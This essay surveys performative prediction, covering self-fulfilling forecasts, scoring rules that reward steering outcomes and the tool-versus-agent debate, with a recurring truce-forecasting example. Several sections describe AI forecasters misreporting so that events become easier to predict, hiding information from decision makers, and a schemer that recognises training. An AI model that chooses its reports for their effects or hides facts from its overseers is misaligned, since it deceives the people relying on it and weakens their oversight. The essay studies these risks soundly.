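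When a response depends on a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose peacekeepers deploy only if the forecast risk reaches 50 per cent, and their arrival cuts the risk from 70 to 20 per cent. Any forecast below 50 is then too low, because the risk stays at 70, and any forecast of 50 or more is too high, because the risk falls to 20. Grunberg (1986) argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. That may be true, but guardrails and official alert levels use thresholds, so the exceptions could be common in oversight.

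### What picks among correct answers

In the example of the nervous armies, three different forecasts would be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system gives. A programmer might have the system search upwards from zero and stop at the first solution, so that it always forecasts 15 per cent. A system that starts from last month's forecast will tend to repeat it. One that starts from the records of a more violent period may settle at 85 per cent, and that forecast will keep proving correct.

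The programmer may never have thought about the truce, and none of these rules selects the number for its effect, so none of them is steering. Each still helps determine whether the truces hold. The rule "of the correct forecasts, announce the one with the fewest collapses" would be steering. It would produce the same 15 per cent as the search from zero, so the office could not tell the two rules apart by comparing forecasts with events.

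This supports part of the critics' claim, because a system can have more than one answer open to it even when the question is precise and the accuracy checks are strict. The rest of their claim does not follow, because a system that influences the outcome through an arbitrary search rule has no aim and would not defend the result against anyone. Rewarding the system for accuracy would add another selection rule. The office could also publish a range, but people would react to that too.

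Human forecasters may have let the likely effect of a forecast decide what to publish. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) repeats a story that the economist James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. In the summer of 1929, an assistant at the Harvard Economic Service, which sold business forecasts, noticed that its charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in business conditions to justify this and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential service could itself damage the markets, so he suppressed it. Fair and colleagues found only mild support for the story in the data, and the service had in fact published fairly gloomy letters that spring. If the story is true, subscribers had no way of knowing that the forecast they received was based partly on a view of what they ought to hear.

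### The machine-learning version

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning under the name "performative prediction", meaning a prediction that changes the likelihood of what it predicts. Researchers in the field had usually assumed that data come from a fixed source that the model cannot affect. The new framework replaces that source with a "distribution map", which gives the data that the world would produce in response to each model a developer might deploy. The reaction function f(p) is a very simple distribution map. Economists in the 1950s had considered a single public forecast that moved a whole market, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction about each borrower or patient, and the effects add up.

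Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two standards for such a model. It is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the data produced by using it. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Stability is much easier to check, because the developer needs only the data already coming in. They compare stable models to echo chambers, and a truce office that has settled on 85 per cent fits the comparison well, because nothing in its records gives it a reason to change the forecast.

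Developers commonly deal with changing data by retraining the model repeatedly. The 2020 work proved that this leads to a single stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to the model, relative to certain properties of the error measure. For a single probability and squared error, the condition is that the reaction function's slope is below 1 everywhere. The reaction function for the nervous armies does not meet this condition because its slope is 1.2 in the middle, and retraining can end at 15 or 85 per cent depending on where it began.

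Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a performative model can reduce its error in two ways. It can fit present conditions better, which is ordinary learning, or it can push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They call the second "steering". A recommendation system, for example, might learn what its users already like or move them towards tastes it can predict more easily.

The problem of finding a correct forecast is now largely solved. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always efficiently find well-calibrated forecasts, even when the forecasts shape the events they predict. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the events to which it assigns a 30 per cent chance actually happen. The guarantee also holds within many subgroups of cases, so a forecaster cannot appear calibrated only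 because its errors about one group offset opposite errors about another.

The forecaster publishes a number, records the outcome, and keeps a running total of its errors, giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts like the present one. It then looks for a forecast at which this total is zero, to avoid repeating past errors in the same direction. After many rounds, the finished forecaster handles each new case by picking one of its past forecasting rules at random. The method does not require knowledge of the reaction function, which may jump at thresholds.

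This answers much of Palacio-Vera's objection about how much a forecaster would have to know, but it needs many cases that react in the same way. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A bank can collect that many loans, but a truce office would struggle to find that many truces. And in the truce example, the guarantee would hold at both 15 per cent and 85 per cent.

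Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can predict very poorly. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely when it is higher. No single forecast is then correct. But a forecaster that switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more is right on average, because the two errors cancel, and a check that treats nearly equal forecasts alike will not detect them. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 per cent for a coin toss, and about the worst any forecast can do here. Always forecasting 0 would have made the event happen one time in a hundred, with an average squared error of only 0.01, and always forecasting 100 per cent would have done equally well.

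Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasting is not enough, and that a good predictor "needs to actively steer the data". That is reasonable if the aim is a small error, but it is a worrying standard for oversight. If the event is a war, a system that always forecasts 0 per cent and one that always forecasts 100 per cent have the same excellent score, but war almost always follows the second system's forecasts. Perdomo notes that a developer can instead choose an error measure that rewards a particular outcome. This would at least make the steering explicit and require someone to state which outcome they wanted.

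### What can be wrong with a true forecast

King and Mertens think the trouble with self-fulfilling predictions is that it is hard to complain about a prediction that came true. Most of these predictions begin with what King and Mertens call a process mistake, in which people treat something as independent of their work when their work affects it. For example, a lender sees a borrower's riskiness as a fact to discover, then charges a higher rate that makes default more likely.

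King and Mertens's main example is of police captains who receive daily predictions of crime "hotspots" from the same software. A bug has made the predictions essentially random, but nobody knows. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots. More officers record more crime, so the predictions seem to come true and she has no reason to doubt them. A second captain changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many. Crime there turns out to be ordinary, and she asks what has gone wrong. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so they record less crime there, and she too notices a mismatch. The predictions were equally bad for all three, but the first captain saw no sign of it because her response fulfilled them. King and Mertens call this "errors without error signals". Merton had made a similar point when he wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy perpetuates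 a "reign of error".

In the first captain's district, the amount of crime may have stayed the same while the amount officers recorded changed. The same could happen with a truce. If the office sends observers wherever the forecast is high, they will report more violations there, and the forecast will look accurate even if the armies behave the same everywhere.

A forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts even when everyone involved understands that it will. King and Mertens describe doctors who withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome. Nobody wants the death for its own sake, but if the prognosis was wrong, the death conceals the error.

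Responsibility is also hard to assign. If a truce collapses, the forecaster can say it only estimated the risk, and the commanders can say they only prepared for what was forecast. Both answers are sincere, and neither party meant to end the truce. King and Mertens think responsibility becomes harder to assign when an organisation separates the analysts who make predictions from the managers who use them, as companies are often advised to do.

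The usual way to check a forecaster is to compare its predictions with events, but that fails here because the events agree with the predictions. King and Mertens suggest controlled studies in which some cases go ahead without the forecast, but say that practical work often cannot wait for such a study. A truce office, for example, might have a long record of being right when it forecasts 85 per cent. To learn that 15 per cent would also have been right, it would have to withhold its forecast from some of the armies or tell them 15 per cent.

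## Would a system rewarded only for accuracy steer events?

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a short story about a machine that learns to predict whatever its owners ask about. The story raises the worry that a system rewarded only for accuracy would use its forecasts to make the world easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, investors may buy and push prices up. The reward for accuracy could lead the oracle to move the market even if nobody gave it that goal.

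In the example of the nervous armies, forecasts of about 15, 50 and 85 per cent would all be correct once announced. A reward based on the usual formulas for measuring accuracy would not choose neutrally among them, because those formulas give the best score to other forecasts, which are wrong.

### What a scoring rule pays for

The logarithmic scoring rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster that gives a truce a 70 per cent chance of collapsing scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if the truce collapses, and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it holds. Scores closer to zero are better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, to train large language models to predict text.

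The rule is proper, which means that an honest forecast earns the best expected score when forecasts do not affect events. If a truce has a 30 per cent chance of collapse whatever anyone announces, a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.61 on average. Any other forecast scores lower on average. A forecast of 10 per cent, for example, scores −0.76.

However, even a perfectly informed and honest forecaster scores higher on some questions than on others. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it averages −0.69 on coin tosses and −0.33 on events with a 10 per cent chance. This is harmless as long as the forecaster can't influence which questions it gets or how the events turn out. If its forecasts can make a 50-50 event nearly certain, it gets a higher score for doing so.

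Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, separate these two parts of the score. The separation is easiest to see with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. If the forecast is p and the true chance after the announcement is f, the average penalty is

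(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures misreporting. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when f is 50 per cent. A forecaster that can change f may therefore gain from a small misreport that makes the event much more predictable.

### The truce, scored

This is what happens with the nervous armies. The table applies the logarithmic rule to their reaction function.

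| Forecast announced | Chance of collapse that follows | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | −0.36 |
| 15% | 15% | −0.42 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 85% | 85% | −0.42 |
| 94% | 89% | −0.36 |

The best-scoring forecasts are about 6 and 94 per cent, and both are wrong. If the system announces 6 per cent instead of 15, it loses about 0.015 points for misreporting but gains about 0.07 because the truce becomes more predictable. Commanders who believe the forecast will underestimate the danger by almost half. The office could discover this by comparing forecasts with events, but it would need nearly 190 truces for the gap to reach twice the statistical error.

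A system that chose 6 per cent for this reason would be steering, because it picked the number for its effect on the armies. The effect here is welcome, since 11 truces in a hundred collapse instead of 15. But a forecast of 94 per cent would earn the same score, and 89 truces in a hundred would then collapse. A system rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either forecast, so a rounding error could decide which one it gives.

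A small change breaks the tie. Suppose 12 truces in 100, rather than 10, fail when the office announces no risk, while 90 in 100 still fail when it announces certain collapse. Peace is now slightly harder to predict than war. The best low forecast scores −0.41 and the best high forecast scores −0.36, so a system that maximised its score would forecast war, and war would usually follow.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive-care unit provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 per cent. Among patients of a certain type, 90 per cent die without the extra care and 20 per cent die with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70 per cent leads to care that lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. Forecasting exactly 70 per cent earns the best average score, −0.44, but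 nobody then gets the extra care. A slightly higher forecast would save 70 patients in every hundred but score −1.03 on average.

Hudson also repeats a warning from earlier work that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". This is true, but it doesn't mean that rewarding accuracy always encourages harm, since peace can be very predictable too. As the truce shows, whether it encourages harm or peace depends on details that the score's designers may not have considered.

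### Why the honest forecast so seldom wins

The truce is a typical case. Moving the announced number very slightly away from an honest forecast adds almost no penalty for misreporting, because that penalty is at its minimum there. But the move also changes the chance of the event, which affects the average score. Under the logarithmic rule, this second effect, per unit change in the forecast, is the slope of the reaction function multiplied by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the forecast. At the lowest self-consistent forecast, 14.6 per cent before rounding, the slope is 0.6 and the logarithm is −1.76, so the product is −1.06. Lowering the forecast by one percentage point therefore raises the average score by about 0.01.

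For a yes-or-no question, the effect disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random from a broad family, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being self-consistent, excluding reports that rule some outcome out completely. They also prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, which normally makes honesty the only best policy, there are situations where only one honest forecast exists and a different report scores better.

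Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the probability of the event f(p) = 0.245 + 0.5p, so that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point of risk. The only forecast that matches the risk it produces is 49 per cent. Under the Brier score, however, the average penalty is 0.245 + 0.01p, which is smallest when p is zero. The system therefore gets its best score by forecasting no risk, even though the event then happens about one time in four.

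Even when people react only mildly to a forecast, a forecaster that maximises its score can choose what to predict, because it isn't required to be honest. An honest forecaster would have no choice, since only one forecast would remain correct.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated how large the errors might be by simulating 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, and scoring reports with a version of the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was at least 0.138. These simplified worlds assume that outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, so the results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

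A better scoring rule can partly help. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the best report arbitrarily close to honest, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. These rules reward precision very unevenly, so a forecaster might have an enormous incentive to be precise near 67 per cent and almost none near 50. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule achieves this closeness. Even where the method works, it favours either the lowest or the highest of several self-consistent forecasts, so in the case of the nervous armies the best-scoring forecast would still be one of the extremes.

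Another possibility is to penalise misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecaster whose reports pull events towards them and who may face an audit. If an event starts with a 30 per cent chance, and that chance moves 40 per cent of the way towards the forecast, then without audits a forecast of zero gets the best expected Brier score. If audits impose an average fine equal to the squared difference between the forecast and 30 per cent, the best forecast rises to about 23 per cent. Larger fines bring it closer to 30 per cent but never all the way.

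Chan also considers cases where a forecast makes the event less likely, as when voters stay at home because their candidate looks certain to win. The forecaster then moves its reports towards 50 per cent, because an extreme forecast would make the race closer and harder to call. Without knowing how people will react, no one can tell in which direction the forecasts will be wrong. The audits are also difficult because they assume an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the truth. Chan concedes that it is also unclear how to fine an algorithm.

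Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the system only for the part of the score that concerns misreporting. After several comparable cases have received the same forecast, the scorer can estimate how unpredictable the event was and remove that part from the score. This removes the reward for making events easy to predict. But forecasts of 15 and 85 per cent would then both earn a perfect score, and whether the truce held would again depend on where the system happened to start its search.

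### Forecasts for options nobody takes

An office can avoid some of these problems by asking for conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if it takes a given action. In the earlier example of peacekeepers who deploy observers once the forecast reaches 50 per cent, no single forecast was correct, but a conditional forecast of 70 per cent risk without observers and 20 per cent with them is correct whatever the peacekeepers decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome.

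But the office can check only the forecast for the action it takes. Othman and Sandholm gave an example in 2010 that Hudson retells with abstract actions and outcomes. To adapt it to the truce, suppose mediators can propose either a prisoner exchange or joint patrols. The exchange has a 50 per cent chance of getting both armies to extend the truce, and the patrols 25 per cent. The mediators will propose whichever has the better forecast.

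If the system reports both probabilities honestly, the mediators propose the exchange and the system scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it instead gives the exchange only a 20 per cent chance, they propose the patrols, and its expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.56. The second score is higher because a probable failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. The false forecast halves the mediators' chance of an extension, and because they never try the exchange, they never see evidence that the forecast was wrong.

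The system could do this for years and keep an excellent record, because the armies accept about a quarter of the mediators' proposals for patrols, as forecast. This makes the manipulation harder to detect than the false forecast of 6 per cent, which a long enough record would expose.

Boeken and colleagues describe the same effect in traffic. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there, which sends drivers to Route B, and then be rewarded for accurately forecasting traffic on Route B. In Hudson's intensive-care example, the predictor scores best by reporting 90 per cent mortality without extra care and an even higher figure with it, so the staff withhold the extra care even though it works.

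Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision maker relies on one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's best policy in every case. A symmetric rule rewards accuracy without regard to which outcomes are good. Boeken and colleagues' theorem covers other ways of turning forecasts into decisions. They showed that with ordinary scoring rules, some decision procedures give the forecaster a reason to misreport even its forecast for the option that the decision maker takes.

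One solution is to drop the symmetry and reward the forecaster for good outcomes. A system rewarded for extensions of the truce would have no reason to make the prisoner exchange look unpromising. But someone would have to define a good outcome, and the system would have an open stake in the result. People who wanted a pure forecaster hoped to avoid that stake. Hudson instead has several forecasters compete.

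### What training on past data rewards

The arguments above concern the forecast that would score best, but a real system might never search for it. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to Demski's story, John Maxwell offered the prize to anyone who could clearly explain how an ordinary predictor would go wrong.

Developers usually train a predictor on records of past events. They show it a situation, compare its forecast with what happened, and adjust it by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the model's internal numbers that would have improved its score. The recorded outcome stays the same whatever the model forecasts. For example, if a truce collapsed in 2015, the model's score doesn't improve when it gives an answer that would have saved the truce.

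Maxwell argues that a predictor rewarded only for accuracy has no special awareness of itself and treats data about its own past forecasts like any other data. To choose a self-fulfilling forecast, it would need the extra step of working out what would follow from announcing each candidate. Without that step, it reports its estimate. Maxwell illustrates the step with a famous stock analyst who believes a company's shares are overvalued. Publishing that opinion would lower the price and make the column wrong, so the analyst looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it.

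Repeated retraining does not change this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which each round of optimisation still takes the latest data as given, even if earlier forecasts affected them. That is why retraining in the nervous armies example led to a forecast of 15 or 85 per cent, and never to 6 or 94, which would have scored higher. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several related methods also settle on or near self-consistent forecasts.

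A system can still influence events without searching for a better score. A commenter on Maxwell's post imagined a system that predicts either A or B in each round, in proportion to how often it has seen each happen. When it predicts A, A follows 99 times in 100, and when it predicts B, B always follows. If it begins by predicting each half the time, B happens in 50.5 per cent of rounds, so it predicts B slightly more often, which makes B more frequent still, until it predicts only B.

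A small change to the example shows that the system does not seek out the more predictable outcome, although it appeared to. If a prediction of B comes true only 98 times in 100, the same system settles on predicting A in two-thirds of rounds and B in the rest, even though it would be right more often if it always predicted A. It keeps adjusting its forecasts to outcomes they helped produce, rather than choosing forecasts that would make the outcomes easier to predict.

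Maxwell's follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes other ways a system could reach a self-consistent forecast by accident. Officials might ask it the same question repeatedly, with the system taking its last answer into account each time, until the answer stops changing. Or one predictor might treat another as always right. If it revises its predicted future until it is consistent, it will tend to discard any version in which the other predictor's forecast is false. Neither system needs to be self-aware, yet both could determine whether a truce holds, as arbitrarily as a program that searches upwards from zero.

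### How the incentive could return

Hudson identifies four routes by which a system might nevertheless come to choose forecasts for their effects.

One is search. A model may consider several possible answers, estimate how each would score, and give the one with the highest estimate. Its developers may have built it to do this, or it may have learned to because searching improved its results in training. If it can predict how the armies will react, it will find 6 and 94 per cent even though its training never rewarded it for moving an army.

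Selection among models could also produce steering. Suppose ten companies sell forecasting systems to ten truce offices, and after some years the offices all switch to the system with the best record. A system whose forecasts happened to make the armies it tracked more predictable will have an advantage, even though nobody at the company intended this and gradient descent never rewarded it. Developers apply the same pressure when they train many versions and keep the highest-scoring ones.

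Hudson also points to generalisation, in which a model learns from historical records that it could not affect and then keeps the learned behaviour in a setting where its answers can affect events. The remaining route is that developers may build powerful models without gradient-based updates, so the reassuring argument about gradients would not apply.

Generalisation is the most disputed of these. People who fear it argue that a very capable predictor constantly makes small decisions, such as which evidence to examine and which calculation to continue, and that training has shaped all of them to improve its score. They argue that once the system could affect events, it would naturally use that ability to improve its score too. It would have behaved perfectly on past data, because it could not influence past events.

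Critics answer that this argument presupposes a dangerous system without explaining how training would produce one. Gradient descent builds a model gradually, so a skilled schemer would have to develop from a clumsy one, which would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort a forecast to influence someone. That forecast would be less accurate, so training would weaken whatever had produced it. Critics add that the training data's failure to rule out scheming is not a reason to expect it. The data also don't rule out a model that behaves well in training and then displays pictures of paperclips once in use, but few people expect that.

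The reply is that early versions might never make the mistake, because by the time they understood enough to attempt any influence, they would also be able to recognise training. Good results on past data would then fit a system that estimates the truth and one that maximises its score equally well. The critics seem right that nothing in the training data specifically favours the second system, but nothing there counts against it either. Which system emerges would depend on the kind of solution the training method finds more easily.

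### Experiments from 2020

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the selection route on very small systems. It compared plain training with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. The researchers set up the test so that forecasting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first vary less in the next round. This made the current forecast less accurate but later ones more accurate. Systems trained with plain gradient descent kept their forecasts near zero. Those trained with population-based training often forecast above 0.5 for the second number, especially when there were many copies of the system and they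 were replaced frequently.

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. The researchers set the system to maximize only its present reward, so it should have defected every time. It almost always did with plain training, but with population-based training it often cooperated, as though it had learned to maximize future rewards too.

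Even without selection, Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, went wrong in three of five runs and cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The system usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher whichever move it made. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating. A truce office could make a similar mistake if its forecasts rarely changed. Low forecasts would tend to coincide with calm months, partly because the previous month's low forecast had calmed the armies.

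Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than plain training did, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in systems more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less change than plain training. This fits the earlier point that a system must predict well to steer events.

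The simulation was a toy model, and its designers built it so that recommendations would change users in any case. They also chose the incentives to exploit influence in the other two tests. The experiments show that changing only the training method, and not how the system is scored, can produce a system that exploits its own influence. A simple remedy was to move the systems between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own past effects. This worked in the first two tests but failed in the news service.

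### Reinforcement learning on forecasting questions

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to forecast. The model answers a question, receives a score, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. Whether this rewards the model for influencing events depends on which questions the developers use.

When a model is trained on questions about past events, its answers cannot change the outcomes, so a proper scoring rule still favours honesty and the training does not directly reward influence. This training may still make steering through generalisation more likely if the model learns to look for whatever answer will score highest. On past questions, that habit and honest estimation produce the same numbers, so a developer could not tell from the scores which one the model had learned.

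Questions about future events are different if people see the system's answers beforehand, because the answers can then affect what happens. A critic commenting on Maxwell's post argued that if developers publish a system's forecasts and then reward it according to what happened, training will tend to favor versions that account for their own effects. Maxwell agreed that this would be closer to reinforcement learning but said the post was about a different design. The critic replied that developers might set up this kind of training while believing that they were only training a predictor.

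The difference is in how the system learns from a result. Suppose it forecasts 15 per cent and the truce holds. Gradient descent on the recorded outcome would adjust the system towards forecasts that would have been better given that the truce held. Reinforcement learning would adjust it towards forecasts that have tended to earn more, including those that earned more because they changed what the armies did. If the system varied its forecasts a little and kept moving towards higher scores, it would pass 15 per cent and continue down to 6. Starting from 55, it would pass 85 and end near 94.

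This would take a great deal of experience. Scores vary so much from one truce to the next that the system would need about 1,350 truces at each forecast before the advantage of forecasting 6 per cent rather than 15 was twice its statistical error, and no truce office will ever have that many. A service that forecasts traffic or clicks could collect as many cases in minutes, so a live reward is much more likely to teach a system to steer drivers or readers than armies. Such a system would endanger truces mainly if the same model also forecast them and carried over what it had learned about improving its score by influencing events.

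## How can an adviser that never disobeys still decide the outcome?

An office that receives a forecast from an AI still has to decide how to respond, and sooner or later someone will ask the AI about that too. For example, the office might first ask how likely a truce is to collapse, then ask which plan would best preserve it. Since at least 2012, people concerned with AI risk have argued over whether a system is safe if it answers such questions and leaves people to act on the answers.

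### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that an AI that only advises would be much safer than one that acts. He was reviewing an institute that hoped to build a superintelligent AI with carefully designed goals, and he thought it had neglected this simpler option, which he called "tool" AI.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. In general, a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed body of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. If programmers can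 separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act. And because the tool isn't programmed to maximise anything when it displays its results, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

Some people had objected to Karnofsky's view on the grounds that a tool would need to gather data, perhaps by dangerous means. He answered that it could work with the data it had and print a suggestion about what else to collect. Others said that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to take the time to install carefully designed goals either.

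Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can do this for a hard problem. Anyone can work out the effect of any move on a Rubik's cube, yet researchers took some 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. The tool, which Yudkowsky called a "planning oracle", would report a good plan that its search happened to find, and a different search would have found a different plan.

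Deciding what to show users is also hard. If you asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why you should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. Designers could require explanations that people can follow, but the system would then have to model its users and choose among explanations by their effect on what users believe. Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells him he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life. His death makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

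In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, one reader suggested trying to prove that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. The person who replied rejected this claim and accepted that tools might be somewhat safer, but doubted that the mathematics of a safe tool would be much easier to get right.

### How a request for a plan selects answers by their results

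A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted the argument for discussion, pointed out an ambiguity in Karnofsky's program. Its prediction step could estimate what will happen if people carry out a plan, or what will happen if the program displays the plan, and these can lead to different answers.

Suppose the truce office asks for the plan most likely to keep the truce going for a year. Without a plan, the chance of that is 60 per cent. Joint patrols would raise it to 80 per cent, and the office would certainly agree to them. A buffer zone would raise it to 90 per cent, but it means evicting several villages, so the office has only a 50 per cent chance of agreeing.

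A program that scores plans as if people had carried them out displays the buffer zone, because 90 beats 80. A program that scores what follows from each display has to allow for refusals:

| What the program displays | Chance the office agrees | Chance the truce lasts if it agrees | Chance the truce lasts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint patrols | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Buffer zone, evictions explained | 50% | 90% | 75% |
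| Buffer zone, evictions left out | 95% | 90% | 88.5% |

If this program has to explain the evictions, it displays the patrols, and the office never learns about the buffer zone. If it can choose its wording, it displays the buffer zone without mentioning the evictions, and every sentence on the screen may still be true. Leaving out the evictions scores better because the office asked only about the truce, and the score doesn't count what happens to the villages.

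A program that scores plans as if carried out steers the truce towards a goal that the office chose, which is what asking for the best plan means. A program that scores displays steers both the truce and the office. A plain forecast doesn't have to steer either one, because the right answer to "how likely is collapse?" is the true probability.

Karnofsky's description fits a program that scores each plan by what would happen if people carried it out, and he also wanted it to show the alternatives. Read that way, his proposal holds up fairly well against Yudkowsky's criticism. But a developer who tunes a planning system on whether its customers end up with lasting truces is building, perhaps without noticing, a system that scores its advice by what happens after people receive it.

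### Why tools may not stay tools

Even a well-built tool might not remain a tool for long. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Human approval takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision a trading program makes, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed, and a rival firm that removes the person can go much faster. People also eventually stop improving the decisions much. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the human's job was to pick among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

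Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculation to continue learns more from the same effort. One critic of the essay replied that most of the intelligence could still come from large models trained to predict fixed data, which agents would use when necessary. This may be right, but an agent would still be in control.

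A tool might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, observes that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the planner's resources well, and one of those resources is the AI. The truce office could ask for the best way to respond to violations and receive the honest answer that it should let the AI dispatch the observers. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* described doing much the same with ordinary scripts. The scripts at first only answer a question, and the administrator lets them act once they have answered it reliably for a while. Developers also have commercial reasons to turn tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it.

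A tool can also have large effects while remaining a tool. Many drivers follow Google Maps even though it controls no traffic lights, and Gwern calls these drivers "appendages" of the program. If it gives each driver the route that looks quickest for that driver, everyone may end up with a slower journey. Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, until they act on the answers without thinking.

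### Is an oracle an agent if people follow it?

The dispute resumed in 2025, in a forum discussion of Scientist AI, the proposed predictor without goals. One reader argued that it is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another replied that whether a system is an agent depends on how developers train it, not on what users do with its answers.

The defender added that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. When people change how they respond, an agent's outputs therefore have to change too. An oracle is supposed to answer by some standard, such as truth, that does not depend on how people respond, so if they respond differently to the same answer, they get a different outcome.

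Suppose the truce office thinks its AI recommends too many drone flights over the front, and decides to halve whatever number it gives. An agent with the goal of ten flights a day will recommend twenty if it predicts the halving. An oracle asked how many daily flights would cover the whole front will still answer "ten", and the office will send five.

The defender set aside self-fulfilling prophecies in a footnote. That is a large exception for oversight, because an honest forecast about the truce may have to change when its readers' habits change. The other side's stronger argument was that many people will use an oracle in very obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. An oracle and a fixed habit of obeying it might together pursue a goal that neither would pursue alone. The defender agreed that people could get more agency out of an oracle by connecting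 it to the world in a feedback loop or asking it for plans, but was much less worried about the plans.

An oracle does not become an agent just because people follow it. Nurses act on thermometer readings, and a thermometer has no goals. But the defender's test looks for a system that overcomes resistance, so it can miss an adviser that meets none. Economists and political scientists have studied how far such an adviser can shape outcomes in its favor.

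### The boss signs and the subordinate decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike. The best project for the boss may or may not be the best one for the subordinate, and at least one project is so bad that neither would want to choose blindly. Both can put effort into finding out which project is which, and either may fail.

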